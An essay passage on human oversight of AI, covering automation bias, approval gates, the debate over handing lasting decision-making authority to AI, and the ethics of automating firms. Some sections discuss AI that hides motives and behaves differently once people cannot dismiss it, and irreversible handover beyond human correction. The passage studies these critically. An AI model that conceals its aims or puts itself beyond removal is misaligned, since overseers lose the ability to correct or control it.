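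Deaths are too rare to compare directly. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to cause only about one death over the distance Waymo had covered. The claim that driverless cars save lives is therefore inferred from the fall in serious injuries. I think that inference is reasonable for Waymo, but it doesn't extend to every company. In 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along the road after another vehicle had knocked her into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permit.

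Waymo replaced a driver. A person who sits in a self-driving car and watches for mistakes has a different job, much closer to the one Bainbridge's operators had. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The safety operator behind the wheel had been watching a television programme on her phone.

### Reviewers who take the blame

Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over the crash but charged the operator, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault for watching the programme, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly. It had also recently reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which removed a colleague who might have kept her alert.

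In 2022, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. The requirement can still do harm, by making a bad system look acceptable. Suppose a council wants to buy software that predicts which parents will neglect their children, and critics point out that it is often wrong. The council can defend the purchase by saying that a social worker will always make the final decision, although nobody has checked whether social workers can spot the software's errors. When the software wrongly flags a family, the council and the vendor can both blame the social worker who agreed with it.

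Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it promises will work. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification. One objection is that this evidence takes time to collect, and meanwhile even a weak reviewer may give a wrongly accused parent somebody to appeal to. This is a good reason to offer a proper appeal to someone who has time to look at the case afresh, but only a weak reason to have a social worker approve fifty scores a day.

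Green's criticism also weakens one argument for limiting AI to requested tasks, which is that a person will then be responsible for what the AI does. It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for an error only if she could have noticed it and had the power to stop it. Otherwise, the record identifies her as the person to punish but doesn't help anyone find out who could have prevented the harm.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

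One remedy for automation bias is to make it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues tried this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation. But they tended to dislike the designs that worked best, which makes those designs hard to sell.

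This kind of friction can make results worse when the AI is better than the person. Everett and colleagues compared physicians who gave their own diagnosis first with physicians who saw the AI's first. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The order also affected the AI. When it received the physician's opinion first, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases sampled, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to keep the physician and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both have finished.

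Bainbridge's remedy for lost skill was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested something similar in 1996 with a flight simulator. Participants flew the simulated aircraft while watching for failures in an automated system that monitored the engines. They missed most of the failures during the first 40 minutes. The researchers then had some participants monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, these participants noticed significantly more of its failures than those who had never taken over. The experiment tested attention within a single day, so we can't infer from it how much practice would preserve a skill for years.

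Airlines limit how long their pilots may work to reduce fatigue, and another common proposal is to rotate people between tasks. Helton and Russell compared interruptions during a long, boring watch and found that complete rest restored attention better than switching tasks. A company that moves tired reviewers between approval queues may therefore gain less than it hopes.

Planted errors can show whether reviewers are still paying attention. Airport scanners insert pictures of weapons into images of ordinary bags and record whether the screener notices. Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI agents, and giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss an error. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Scanners avoid this problem by telling the screener afterwards that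 the weapon was not real. Mitchell and colleagues also note that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results for other purposes.

Telling reviewers how their decisions turned out may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Most of the studies had not told participants whether their answers were right. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better in the studies that had, though the difference was tentative. The result is plausible because it is hard to learn when to trust an AI without finding out when it was wrong.

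Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two and involved one suggestion at a time. An agent may take hundreds of steps in that time. Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies for agents, but nobody has tested most of them on agents.

### When is review worth having?

Review is most valuable when the reviewer knows something that the AI doesn't. A doctor may have watched the patient struggle to stand up, and a manager may have heard that a supplier is about to go out of business. If the reviewer and the AI have only the same file, and the AI reads it better, the reviewer will probably introduce more errors than she corrects. She could still help by handling a separate part of the work, which was associated with better results in the 2026 meta-analysis.

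An organisation can test whether a reviewer improves its results by comparing the AI alone with the AI and its reviewer on cases with known answers. It should count both the errors she fixes and the right answers she changes to wrong ones. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because a reviewer who improved the old model's results may make the new model's worse. Even if she improves the results, she has to prevent more harm than the review costs, and she needs enough time to read the cases and permission to reject the AI's answers without missing a target.

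These tests measure ordinary mistakes, which are frequent enough to be counted, so they provide little evidence about an agent that does something disastrous once in a million actions. A reviewer who prevented that one action might be well worth having, even if he slightly lowered average accuracy. But as Bainbridge explained, people are worst at noticing rare events, so asking someone to watch the agent all day is unlikely to work.

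An approval gate is a better safeguard here because it doesn't require constant attention. The software always stops before it deletes a customer database, so the reviewer only has to pay attention when a request arrives. Requests must be rare enough that reviewers still read them. The reviewer also needs a way to see what the agent is about to delete without relying on the agent's summary.

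## If an AI would decide better, should people hand the decision over?

Keeping a person in charge can lead to more deaths if the person decides worse than the AI would. Physicians who reviewed a good medical AI's answers got fewer right than the AI did alone, and Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Some people conclude that people should let AI decide wherever it decides better.

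A *handover* is the deliberate transfer of lasting decision-making authority from people to AI. Unlike gradual disempowerment, it is chosen, and it goes further than automating a task. A hospital that lets an AI read its scans can return to radiologists next year if it can still hire some, but a parliament that gave an AI permanent control of the health budget would be making a handover.

### The argument for handover

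The argument has three premises:

1. In some field, AI will make better decisions than people.
2. Worse decisions in that field cost lives.
3. If handing over the decisions would save those lives, it is wrong for people to keep control.

It follows that people should hand over decisions in that field. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) attributes similar reasoning to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and to others. On this view, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters argue, for example, that if self-driving cars prove safer, people should drive much less or not at all.

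*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends a much larger handover, covering most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, an ethics blogger whom the research group Forethought hosted as a visiting scholar. He argues that AI could surpass people in virtue, because evolution shaped people without regard to morality, whereas developers can build AI to be compassionate and honest. He adds that AI could surpass people in intelligence and speed, and so handle problems that are too hard for them or arrive too fast.

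He describes three possible futures. In the best, civilisation pursues the right values. In the second, it pursues a compromise between reasonable values. In the third, which he expects if people stay in charge, it pursues nothing in particular. He guesses that the second would have less than a tenth of the value of the best, and the third less than a tenth of the value of the second. If so, keeping people in charge would lose more than 99% of the best future's value. These guesses depend on his view that small moral mistakes become huge ones when a civilisation has the technology to act on them everywhere.

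### How many lives would it save?

Suppose a national transplant service receives 1,000 donor livers a year. If a committee of doctors chooses the recipients, 800 of them are alive five years later, compared with 840 if an AI chooses. Keeping the committee seems to mean that 40 more of each year's recipients die within five years.

But the service could show the committee the AI's choices and let the doctors decide. If 830 recipients then survived, a handover would save only 10 more. People can get much of the benefit of a wise AI by taking its advice, so a defender of handover has to explain what goes wrong when people make the final decision.

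Bentham's Bulldog argues that people would ignore an AI's moral advice. They now spend little time working out how to do the most good, and he expects them to disbelieve an AI whose moral conclusions differ from theirs. One example is the "repugnant conclusion", the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Even if people learned that they ought to create such a world, he thinks they probably wouldn't. He considers this a reason against human control, but anyone who suspects the AI is wrong would want people to be able to refuse.

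His argument from speed is harder to answer, because advice that arrives after the deadline is useless. But it applies only to decisions that can't wait, and the choice of what kind of civilisation to build isn't that urgent.

### How would anyone know that the AI decides better?

The transplant service can test its AI by letting it allocate livers in randomly chosen regions, leaving the committee in charge of the others, and comparing survival rates. This works because the service makes the same kind of decision a thousand times a year and learns the results within a few years. A government can't test constitutions this way, because it can't try out 500 of them.

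Bentham's Bulldog does not want to hand decisions over to today's models, which he considers too inconsistent. He would first want strong evidence that an AI had no hidden motives, was good at philosophy, had stable preferences, would revise its values in response to good arguments, and was intelligent enough for the decisions it would make. He would also want it to have made good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company. He would then have people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI for a period.

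These conditions are sensible, but some are very hard to check. An AI might run a company honestly while the owners can dismiss it, but then behave differently once nobody can. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. They could say whether its arguments convinced them, but a clever AI with mistaken views might convince them too. In a companion essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog concedes that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, though he still thinks AI could do good work on them.

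The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo has the same doubt about an AI's motives. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), she notes that plans for handover usually assume people have satisfied themselves that the AI is benevolent, and says it is unclear how they ever could. Handing over changes little unless the AI disagrees with its advisers, and that is when the problem is worst. If they disagree about something nobody can measure, the advisers have only the AI's word that it is right.

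### Better by whose standard?

Even the 40 extra survivors may not show that the AI is more skilful than the doctors. Perhaps the committee gives some livers to the patients who have waited longest, while the AI gives them to younger patients, who tend to live longer. Suppose 815 recipients survive when engineers make the AI follow the committee's priorities. Then 15 of the 40 extra lives come from better predictions, and the other 25 come from giving less weight to waiting time.

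A trial can show that the AI predicts better, but it can't settle whether waiting time should count for less, because that is a disagreement about fairness. The public might decide to change the rule after seeing its drawbacks, but people can do that without handing the decision to the AI.

For larger decisions, disputes about values can reverse the answer. Bentham's Bulldog compares two theories of how to judge a population. Totalism adds up everyone's wellbeing, while a critical-level theory counts an extra life as an improvement only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. If one world has a trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each, and another has a billion people with 100 each, totalism scores the first at 1,000 billion and the second at 100 billion, so the crowded world is better. If the critical level is 5, each life in the crowded world counts as −4, so that world scores −4,000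 billion and the other scores 95 billion.

Even a superintelligent AI that did these sums perfectly would have to choose a moral theory. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if there are moral facts, a sufficiently reflective AI has a better chance than people of finding them. If there are none, he thinks it should act as though a parliament of moral theories were voting, with seats in proportion to the support each theory would have among people after ideal reflection. In his example, totalists get 50% of the seats, critical-level theorists get 20%, and people who hold a person-affecting view (roughly, that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone) get 30%.

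This is more modest than imposing one theory, but somebody must decide what ideal reflection involves and which views are reasonable enough to get seats in the parliament. People keep the most important choice if they decide these things themselves. If they leave them to the AI, they have no independent way to tell whether the parliament is fair.

### Could people take the decision back?

A handover is much less dangerous if people can reverse it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI would save 10 more lives a year than a committee that takes its advice, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw and would save 100 fewer. Over 20 years, the expected gain is 0.9 × 10 × 20 = 180 lives. If nobody can remove the AI, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 × 20 = 200 lives, so the handover is worse than keeping the committee. If people would notice the flaw and take back control after a year, the expected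 loss is only 10 lives, and the handover is much better than keeping the committee.

For this to work, people have to notice the flaw, have the power to remove the AI and still know how to do its job. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people need to keep human institutions to be able to take decisions back, but that this probably isn't enough, because the larger risk is that those institutions atrophy. For example, a transplant committee might still exist after a decade of meeting once a year to approve the AI's report, but its members may never have chosen a recipient.

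Bentham's Bulldog wants to avoid locking in anyone's present values, so he would hand decisions over only to AIs willing to change theirs. But an AI's willingness to change its values doesn't mean that people can overrule it. He says that a full handover would eventually require giving AIs control of the legal system, and after that no human court could cancel the handover.

One of his preferred routes, giving political and economic rights to digital minds (AIs whose own wellbeing matters morally), would be especially hard to reverse. If 80 billion of them joined 8 billion people as voters, people would have about 9% of the votes. Taking those rights away would mean disenfranchising most of the electorate, which would be a grave wrong if the digital minds had interests of their own. He offers a compromise in which people keep the resources near Earth and AIs direct what happens in distant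 space. That would protect much of what people care about, provided the AIs kept to the deal when they were far more powerful.

### Being right and being in charge

Even if an AI passed every test, shared the public's priorities and let people switch it off, the philosopher David Estlund would say that it had no right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he rejects the old argument that the wise should govern. He grants that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than the rest which those are, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority over anybody. His answer to an expert who claims it does is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a nutritionist may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to control his diet.

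Estlund thought democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than choosing at random would. But he also required a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, and they would disagree about AIs too. A voter who distrusts the company that trained a model can reasonably refuse to be governed by it. Teslo raises a similar objection when she asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in.

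Defenders of handover could borrow a reply from Estlund himself. He imagined a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger never agreed to take orders, but it would be wrong of him to refuse, and Estlund thought this was enough to give the attendant authority over him. Defenders could argue that refusing a wise AI might be equally wrong. But the attendant's authority covers one emergency, where everybody can see what needs doing, and it ends when the ambulances arrive, so the example supports letting an AI direct an evacuation much more than letting one run a country.

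John Danaher applied Estlund's argument to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He worried that under algocracy, or rule by algorithm, people would no longer be able to understand public decisions or take part in them, even if the results were good. Suppose a system refuses a man's disability benefit, and the appeal tribunal can tell him only that the system is right 99% of the time. He can't challenge the reasons for the refusal, because nobody can tell him what they were. Danaher considered resisting such systems and accommodating them, for example through human review, but doubted that either would work without giving up other things people value. Resisting them would mean losing the benefits of better decisions, and human reviewers may not understand a complicated system any better than the man does.

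Governing oneself may also have value apart from its results. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, even if someone else's plan would be better in itself. Citizens who hand their choices to an AI might get better laws, but they would no longer make them. Mill's argument is strongest for choices that mainly affect the person making them, and weaker for the transplant committee, whose mistakes can kill other people.

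Some decisions might need a human because they are moral decisions. Many people think that a person *ought* to decide a prison sentence, whatever anyone prefers. A judge knows what it would be like to lose ten years of her life, and she has to face the defendant, give her reasons, and live with having sent him to prison. In chess, by contrast, people still prefer to watch humans play, decades after computers first beat the best players, but nobody would be wronged if they watched computers instead.

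A defendant might reasonably care more about getting the right sentence than about having a human judge. If AI judges convicted half as many innocent people, insisting on human judges would keep innocent people in prison for the sake of a moral principle. The principle can still matter, but following it does more harm as AI improves. A court could reduce that harm by having AI check the evidence for mistakes while a judge decides what punishment the crime deserves.

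### The people harmed by a refusal

Defenders of handing decisions to AI can reply that people already decide very little for themselves. Airline passengers let the pilot decide how to land the plane, and patients take drugs whose chemistry they can't explain. Bentham's Bulldog describes representative democracy as a kind of handoff, since voters leave most decisions to the people they elect.

Refusing a better decision-maker also harms people. The ten patients who die each year because the committee kept the final word did not agree to die for its right to decide. Healthy people can easily value self-government when it is sick people who die as a result. Anyone who thinks human control is worth any number of lives should be able to say so to the patients' families.

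This is a strong argument for letting AI make many more decisions than it does now. But pilots, doctors and members of parliament have limited jobs, and other people can sue them, dismiss them or vote them out. An AI could work on the same terms. A legislature could save the same ten patients without a handover if it decided how much waiting time should count, let the AI allocate the livers, and kept the power to end the arrangement.

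A permanent transfer would save more lives than a revocable one only if the power to revoke it were itself dangerous. It might be, because legislators could panic after one widely reported mistake and bring back a committee that makes more mistakes than the AI. But a permanent transfer carries the risk that people would be unable to remove a flawed AI, and where nobody can measure the results, they have little basis for thinking that this risk is the smaller one.

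### The dispute of November and December 2026

Until late 2026 this was mostly a debate among philosophers and AI researchers. Then it became a public quarrel between the leading AI companies.

In October, the essayist Scott Alexander defended handing decisions over to AI in *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he distinguished successionism, the view that AI should replace humans even at their expense, from "handoverism", the view that putting trustworthy AIs in control may best serve people's own interests. He found handoverism plausible. Teslo thinks Alexander favours the most extreme version he described, in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

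Teslo's essay appeared on 11 November, three weeks after she moved to San Francisco. It opens with an unnamed employee of a large AI company telling her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. She found that many people there considered this one of the better outcomes, and she thought their utopia looked more like a dystopia. Parekh reports her estimate that some version of the view is held by 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies and by a higher share of people in core roles at the companies. The estimate is a newcomer's impression rather than a survey result, and "some version" includes both people who welcome a handover and people who are only resigned to it.

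A week later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared with its president, Greg Brockman, at the *New York Times'* DealBook Summit. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), Altman said they agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but disagreed about the risks and how to prevent a handover. He also warned that control could pass to AI accidentally as well as deliberately.

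On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that executives at other companies were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources described a consensus among "some employees" that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. She quoted a post on X by Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the expectation of handover a "silent consensus" and told her it was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good.

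Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, he had told the *New York Times* that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though society would need time to adapt. The same month, he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems decide what makes sense to reward in humans and distribute resources accordingly. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

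Amodei replied on X the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that handing governance to AI was "a terrible idea", but that his view was "mixed" on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He said more autonomy in such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and "will save a lot of lives" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accepted that companies may need to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs, and to limit how autonomously AI builds its successors.

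He then accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its story, and observes that the executives may disagree less in practice than their language suggests. All of them sell agents that do more and more work without supervision. They also had commercial reasons to care how they sounded. Anthropic, for example, had gone public only a week before.

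The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the subject. The February remark is consistent with his denial if "life-critical" decisions are ones like steering a car or choosing a dose. It is harder to reconcile if they include running a health service or deciding when to fire a weapon, because an AI that makes enough life-and-death decisions is governing. The AI-run economy in his essay would also be a form of governance, but he presented it as a possibility and did not recommend it.

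Critics disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supported handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thought Axios had described Anthropic's views uncharitably, since everyone who uses a coding agent gives AI some power to decide. He found the denial consistent with everything he knew of Amodei's public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objected that nobody had voted for companies to build machines that replace people, even though Amodei had written that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI.

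Mowshowitz's main criticism applies to every AI company. He argues that most of them know people don't want a handover but have no better plan for what happens after they build superintelligence. The alternatives he has seen are either worse than a handover or so unstable that they would soon lead to one. He therefore thinks every way of avoiding a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, an executive who calls handover a terrible idea while racing to build superintelligence has not really rejected it. His conclusion assumes that competition is too strong for any intermediate arrangement to last, which is less certain than he suggests.

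### What the public wants

If authority depends on what people can accept, public opposition is a reason not to hand decisions over to AI, as well as a practical obstacle to doing so. Williams describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public. Politicians have begun to notice. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

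The polls that Castro cites are consistent with this but don't measure it directly. Some, including one that USC Annenberg released in November, found broad support for more oversight of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey earlier in the year, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. People can object to noise and higher bills without having an opinion about who should allocate donor livers.

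Opinion on handing decisions to AI probably also depends on which decision a pollster asks about. The same person might want a human judge, a driverless taxi, and whichever transplant system saves the most lives. A general question about "giving control to AI" would hide those differences and omit the consequences of keeping humans in charge. To learn how much people value human control, a pollster would have to ask whether they would still want a human committee to allocate organs if that meant ten more deaths a year.

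## Can removing people be justified when human lives do not improve?

Letting an AI allocate donor livers might be worth some loss of human control, because more patients would live. But firms also remove people for reasons unrelated to improving anyone's life. If AI can one day run whole companies, those companies could keep operating even as their benefit to people shrinks to nothing.

Suppose a firm makes cooling equipment for data centres. It used to employ 200 people. AI now runs the whole firm, from design to sales, and most of its customers are firms also run by AI. Replacing the staff added $15 million to its yearly profit. The former staff have found worse jobs or none, which costs them $8 million a year in total. The plant now runs through the night, and its neighbours would need $3 million a year to compensate them for the noise.

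Who gains depends on what the firm does with the extra profit. The table shows two possibilities, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Firm pays the extra profit to shareholders | Firm spends it on new plants for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +15 | 0 |
| Former staff | −8 | −8 |
| Neighbours | −3 | −3 |
| All people together | +4 | −11 |

If the firm pays out the profit, some people gain and others lose, and they can argue about how to share the benefit. If it spends the profit on new plants forever, nobody gains. The shareholders could still sell their shares at a higher price, but the buyers would be paying for dividends they never receive.

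### Must people benefit?

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production". A cooling unit is useful because it keeps a computer running. The computer may be useful because it helps a doctor read a scan, and the scan matters because a patient wants to live. If such a chain never improves anyone's life, nothing in it has a point. On this view, machines and markets are only means, so removing people without improving anyone's life is a waste even if it is profitable.

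Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, defended a similar view in New York in September 2025, before an audience that had come to discuss what should replace humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he said he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing".

The English philosopher Nick Land thinks people have already lost control of their tools. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* explains his claim that modern capitalism reverses means and ends. People build up capital and intelligence to serve their purposes, and then the build-up becomes a purpose in itself. When the essay's writer told Land that the system should go on serving human purposes, Land called the writer a "monkey socialist". Land may be right about where competition leads. The cooling firm could well keep growing after everyone has forgotten why they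 wanted it to. But this would only show that people had lost control of a tool, which doesn't give the tool a better purpose.

The argument from means and ends shows that production must benefit somebody, but not that the beneficiary must be human. Suppose a slaughterhouse replaces the workers who stun its cattle with an AI system. The system costs as much as the workers did, meat gets no cheaper, and the workers move to equally good jobs. But one animal in a hundred used to be conscious when it died, and now almost none are. The change seems clearly worthwhile, even though no human life has improved.

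Human benefit is therefore not strictly necessary. It is harder to reject the weaker requirement that someone's life must go better, and at most firms nobody will benefit unless humans do.

### Output that nobody enjoys

The simplest defence of the cooling firm is that it makes the economy more productive. Under a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, a change counts as efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they actually pay the losers nothing. The firm that pays out its profit meets this test, since its shareholders could hand over the $11 million that others lose and keep $4 million.

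There are good reasons for such a test. Nearly every useful invention hurts somebody, so a rule against hurting anyone would forbid most progress. Hicks also thought that if a society kept making changes that pass the test, almost everyone would be better off in the long run, because people who lose from one change would gain from others.

The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that the test is unnecessary if the winners do pay, since everyone is then better off, and that if they don't, it is hard to see why the losers should care that the winners could have paid. Stealing a bicycle isn't excused because the thief values it more than its owner does and could have bought it.

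Adding up dollars can also give the wrong answer about wellbeing. Suppose the shareholders are ten times as rich as the former staff and the neighbours, and an extra dollar does them a tenth as much good. Their $15 million gain then does about as much good as $1.5 million would do for the others, who have lost $11 million. The change makes people's lives worse overall even though it passes the test.

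Hicks's long-run argument assumes that different people lose each time. That was reasonable when looms replaced weavers and tractors replaced farmhands in different decades, since weavers could buy cheaper bread and farmhands cheaper shirts. If AI can do most jobs, people who depend on wages may lose repeatedly, and lower prices will not help them much if they have no income.

If the firm spends its profit on new plants forever, it fails the test, because there are no winners to compensate the losers. This might not be visible in official statistics. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, leaves out most sales between firms but counts new plants as investment. A group of AI-run firms that built plants for one another could raise GDP every year while people consumed no more than before.

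At present that would be hard to miss, because consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, as Kulveit and colleagues note. They fear that in a later economy almost all activity could serve AI systems. They would count this as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life fell, because people would have lost the chance to use those resources for their own ends. By that standard, the firm's new plants involve a loss that the table doesn't show, since the same steel and electricity could have gone into hospitals.

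In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an extreme case, a society far richer and more technically advanced than any today but with no conscious beings, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Competition might produce such a society if minds that feel nothing turned out to be cheaper. It would produce more than any society in history, but its output would benefit no one.

Catalini and colleagues try to put the question into their model of an AI economy. They measure total welfare as

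*W* = ∫ *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> [*U*(*C*) + *λV*(*X*)] d*t*.

*C* is what people consume, and *U* is the good it does them. *X* is AI output that nobody has checked and that departs from what people intended, and *V* is any good it does AIs. The factor *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> gives less weight to later years. The result depends on *λ*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much *V* counts. At 0, the "parasite" view, *X* only uses up resources that people could have had. At 1, the "successor" view, *X* is the rightful consumption of humanity's heirs, and human consumption could fall to zero without lowering the total if those heirs benefited enough.

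The formula makes the disagreement clear, but it is a poor way to count the interests of AIs. In the model, *X* is zero whenever AI does exactly what people intended. An AI that took great pleasure in obedient work would therefore add nothing to welfare, even at *λ* = 1, while a program with a hidden security hole would count as somebody's consumption. *λ* also combines whether AIs have any wellbeing with how much people should care about it. The first is a question of fact, which a society can't settle by choosing a value for *λ*.

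One could still argue that some output is good in itself. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either. If he was right, a fine proof or symphony that an AI produced for no audience might have some value, though it would be much harder to say this of practical products such as cooling equipment.

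### "A rival will do it anyway"

The firm's managers may answer that they had no choice, because a rival without staff would have taken their customers. The philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between justifications and excuses, in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), helps in assessing this answer. Someone who offers a *justification* accepts responsibility for what she did and argues that it was right, or at least permissible, while someone who offers an *excuse* admits that it was bad but denies that she is fully to blame.

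The managers could cite the rival to argue that their decision was justified because it made little difference. Suppose there was a 90% chance that a rival would have taken over the business and caused the same $11 million of losses. Then their decision added only a tenth of that, or $1.1 million, to the expected harm. If the firm pays its shareholders, the $15 million might outweigh that harm. But if no person gains anything, there is no benefit to outweigh even this smaller harm.

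The managers are also partly responsible for the 90%. If ten firms each expect the others to remove their staff, all ten will remove theirs. Each can then truthfully say that its own decision changed little, although together they caused all of the harm.

The managers would have a better justification if they could show that they did less damage than the rival would have done. For example, they might have removed the staff gradually, paid for retraining and kept the plant quiet at night, knowing that the rival would have done none of this. Choosing the lesser evil in this way can be a good reason to stay in business, but the managers of the cooling firm did not behave any better than the rival would have.

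How well the argument works as an excuse depends on how much the firm stood to lose. Managers have a strong excuse if the firm faced bankruptcy within a year. If they could have kept the staff and still made a profit of $5 million a year instead of $20 million, they were not forced to remove anyone.

These versions of the argument differ most over whether to seek an agreement. Managers who offer an excuse have admitted that the outcome is bad, so they should welcome a rule that stops every firm from removing staff, and be willing to help bring it about. If they say they had no choice while paying lobbyists to block such a rule, the excuse is hard to believe. A lesser-evil justification also applies only while the rival remains a threat, so it gives managers no reason to oppose a rule that would remove the threat. Only people who think that removing staff is good anyway have a reason to oppose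 it, and their argument doesn't depend on the rival.

A firm that says competition forces it to remove people can show that it is sincere by making a conditional promise. It might promise to keep people in charge of its plant as soon as firms with four-fifths of the market agree to do the same. If its rivals refuse, the promise doesn't bind it, so it loses nothing by making the offer. Refusing to make even this promise suggests that competition was not the real reason.

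The argument also gets weaker as the group that uses it gets larger. A firm or a country can blame a rival, but humanity as a whole has no competitor. If people everywhere end up with an economy that benefits none of them, they can't say that someone else would have built it. If they tried to agree and failed, that would be a respectable excuse.

### Owners' rights and other people's losses

Another defence is that shareholders own the firm and may automate it, that its customers agreed to buy, and that nobody has a right to permanent employment.

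Mill accepted much of this. In *On Liberty* he wrote that people who lose a contest for a job or a market have no right to be spared the disappointment, unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. His reason was that letting people compete serves the general interest of mankind. A shopkeeper ruined by a cheaper shop loses his living, but his neighbours pay less for food. When a firm's success benefits no person, this reason no longer applies, so Mill's argument does not justify asking the firm's former staff to accept their loss.

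Libertarians can avoid the problem by appealing to rights instead of the general interest. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may do as they choose with what they have justly acquired, provided they respect the rights of others. On this view, the shareholders don't need to show that automation benefits anyone. But a right to run a pointless firm would only mean that others should not stop them. It would not give the firm a purpose, just as people's right to burn their own money doesn't give them a reason to do it.

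The consent of shareholders and customers doesn't cover anybody else, and different people have different claims:

- **The neighbours** have the strongest claim, because the noise enters homes that belong to them. The firm owes them quiet, or a payment that they are free to refuse.
- **The former staff** did not own their jobs. The firm owes them their notice, their pensions and whatever else it promised. Beyond that, their claim is mainly on the society whose rules allowed the shareholders to gain.
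- **Other citizens** may lose influence if AI-run firms come to dominate the economy and use their wealth to shape the law. Money is a poor remedy for this, since a person's say in government is not for sale.

Shareholders have limited liability, so they don't have to pay the firm's debts if it fails. Parliaments gave them this privilege because they expected the public to benefit from it. A government can reasonably tax the firm to support the people it displaced, or attach conditions to the privilege. Neither takes away anything that the shareholders would have had without the government's help.

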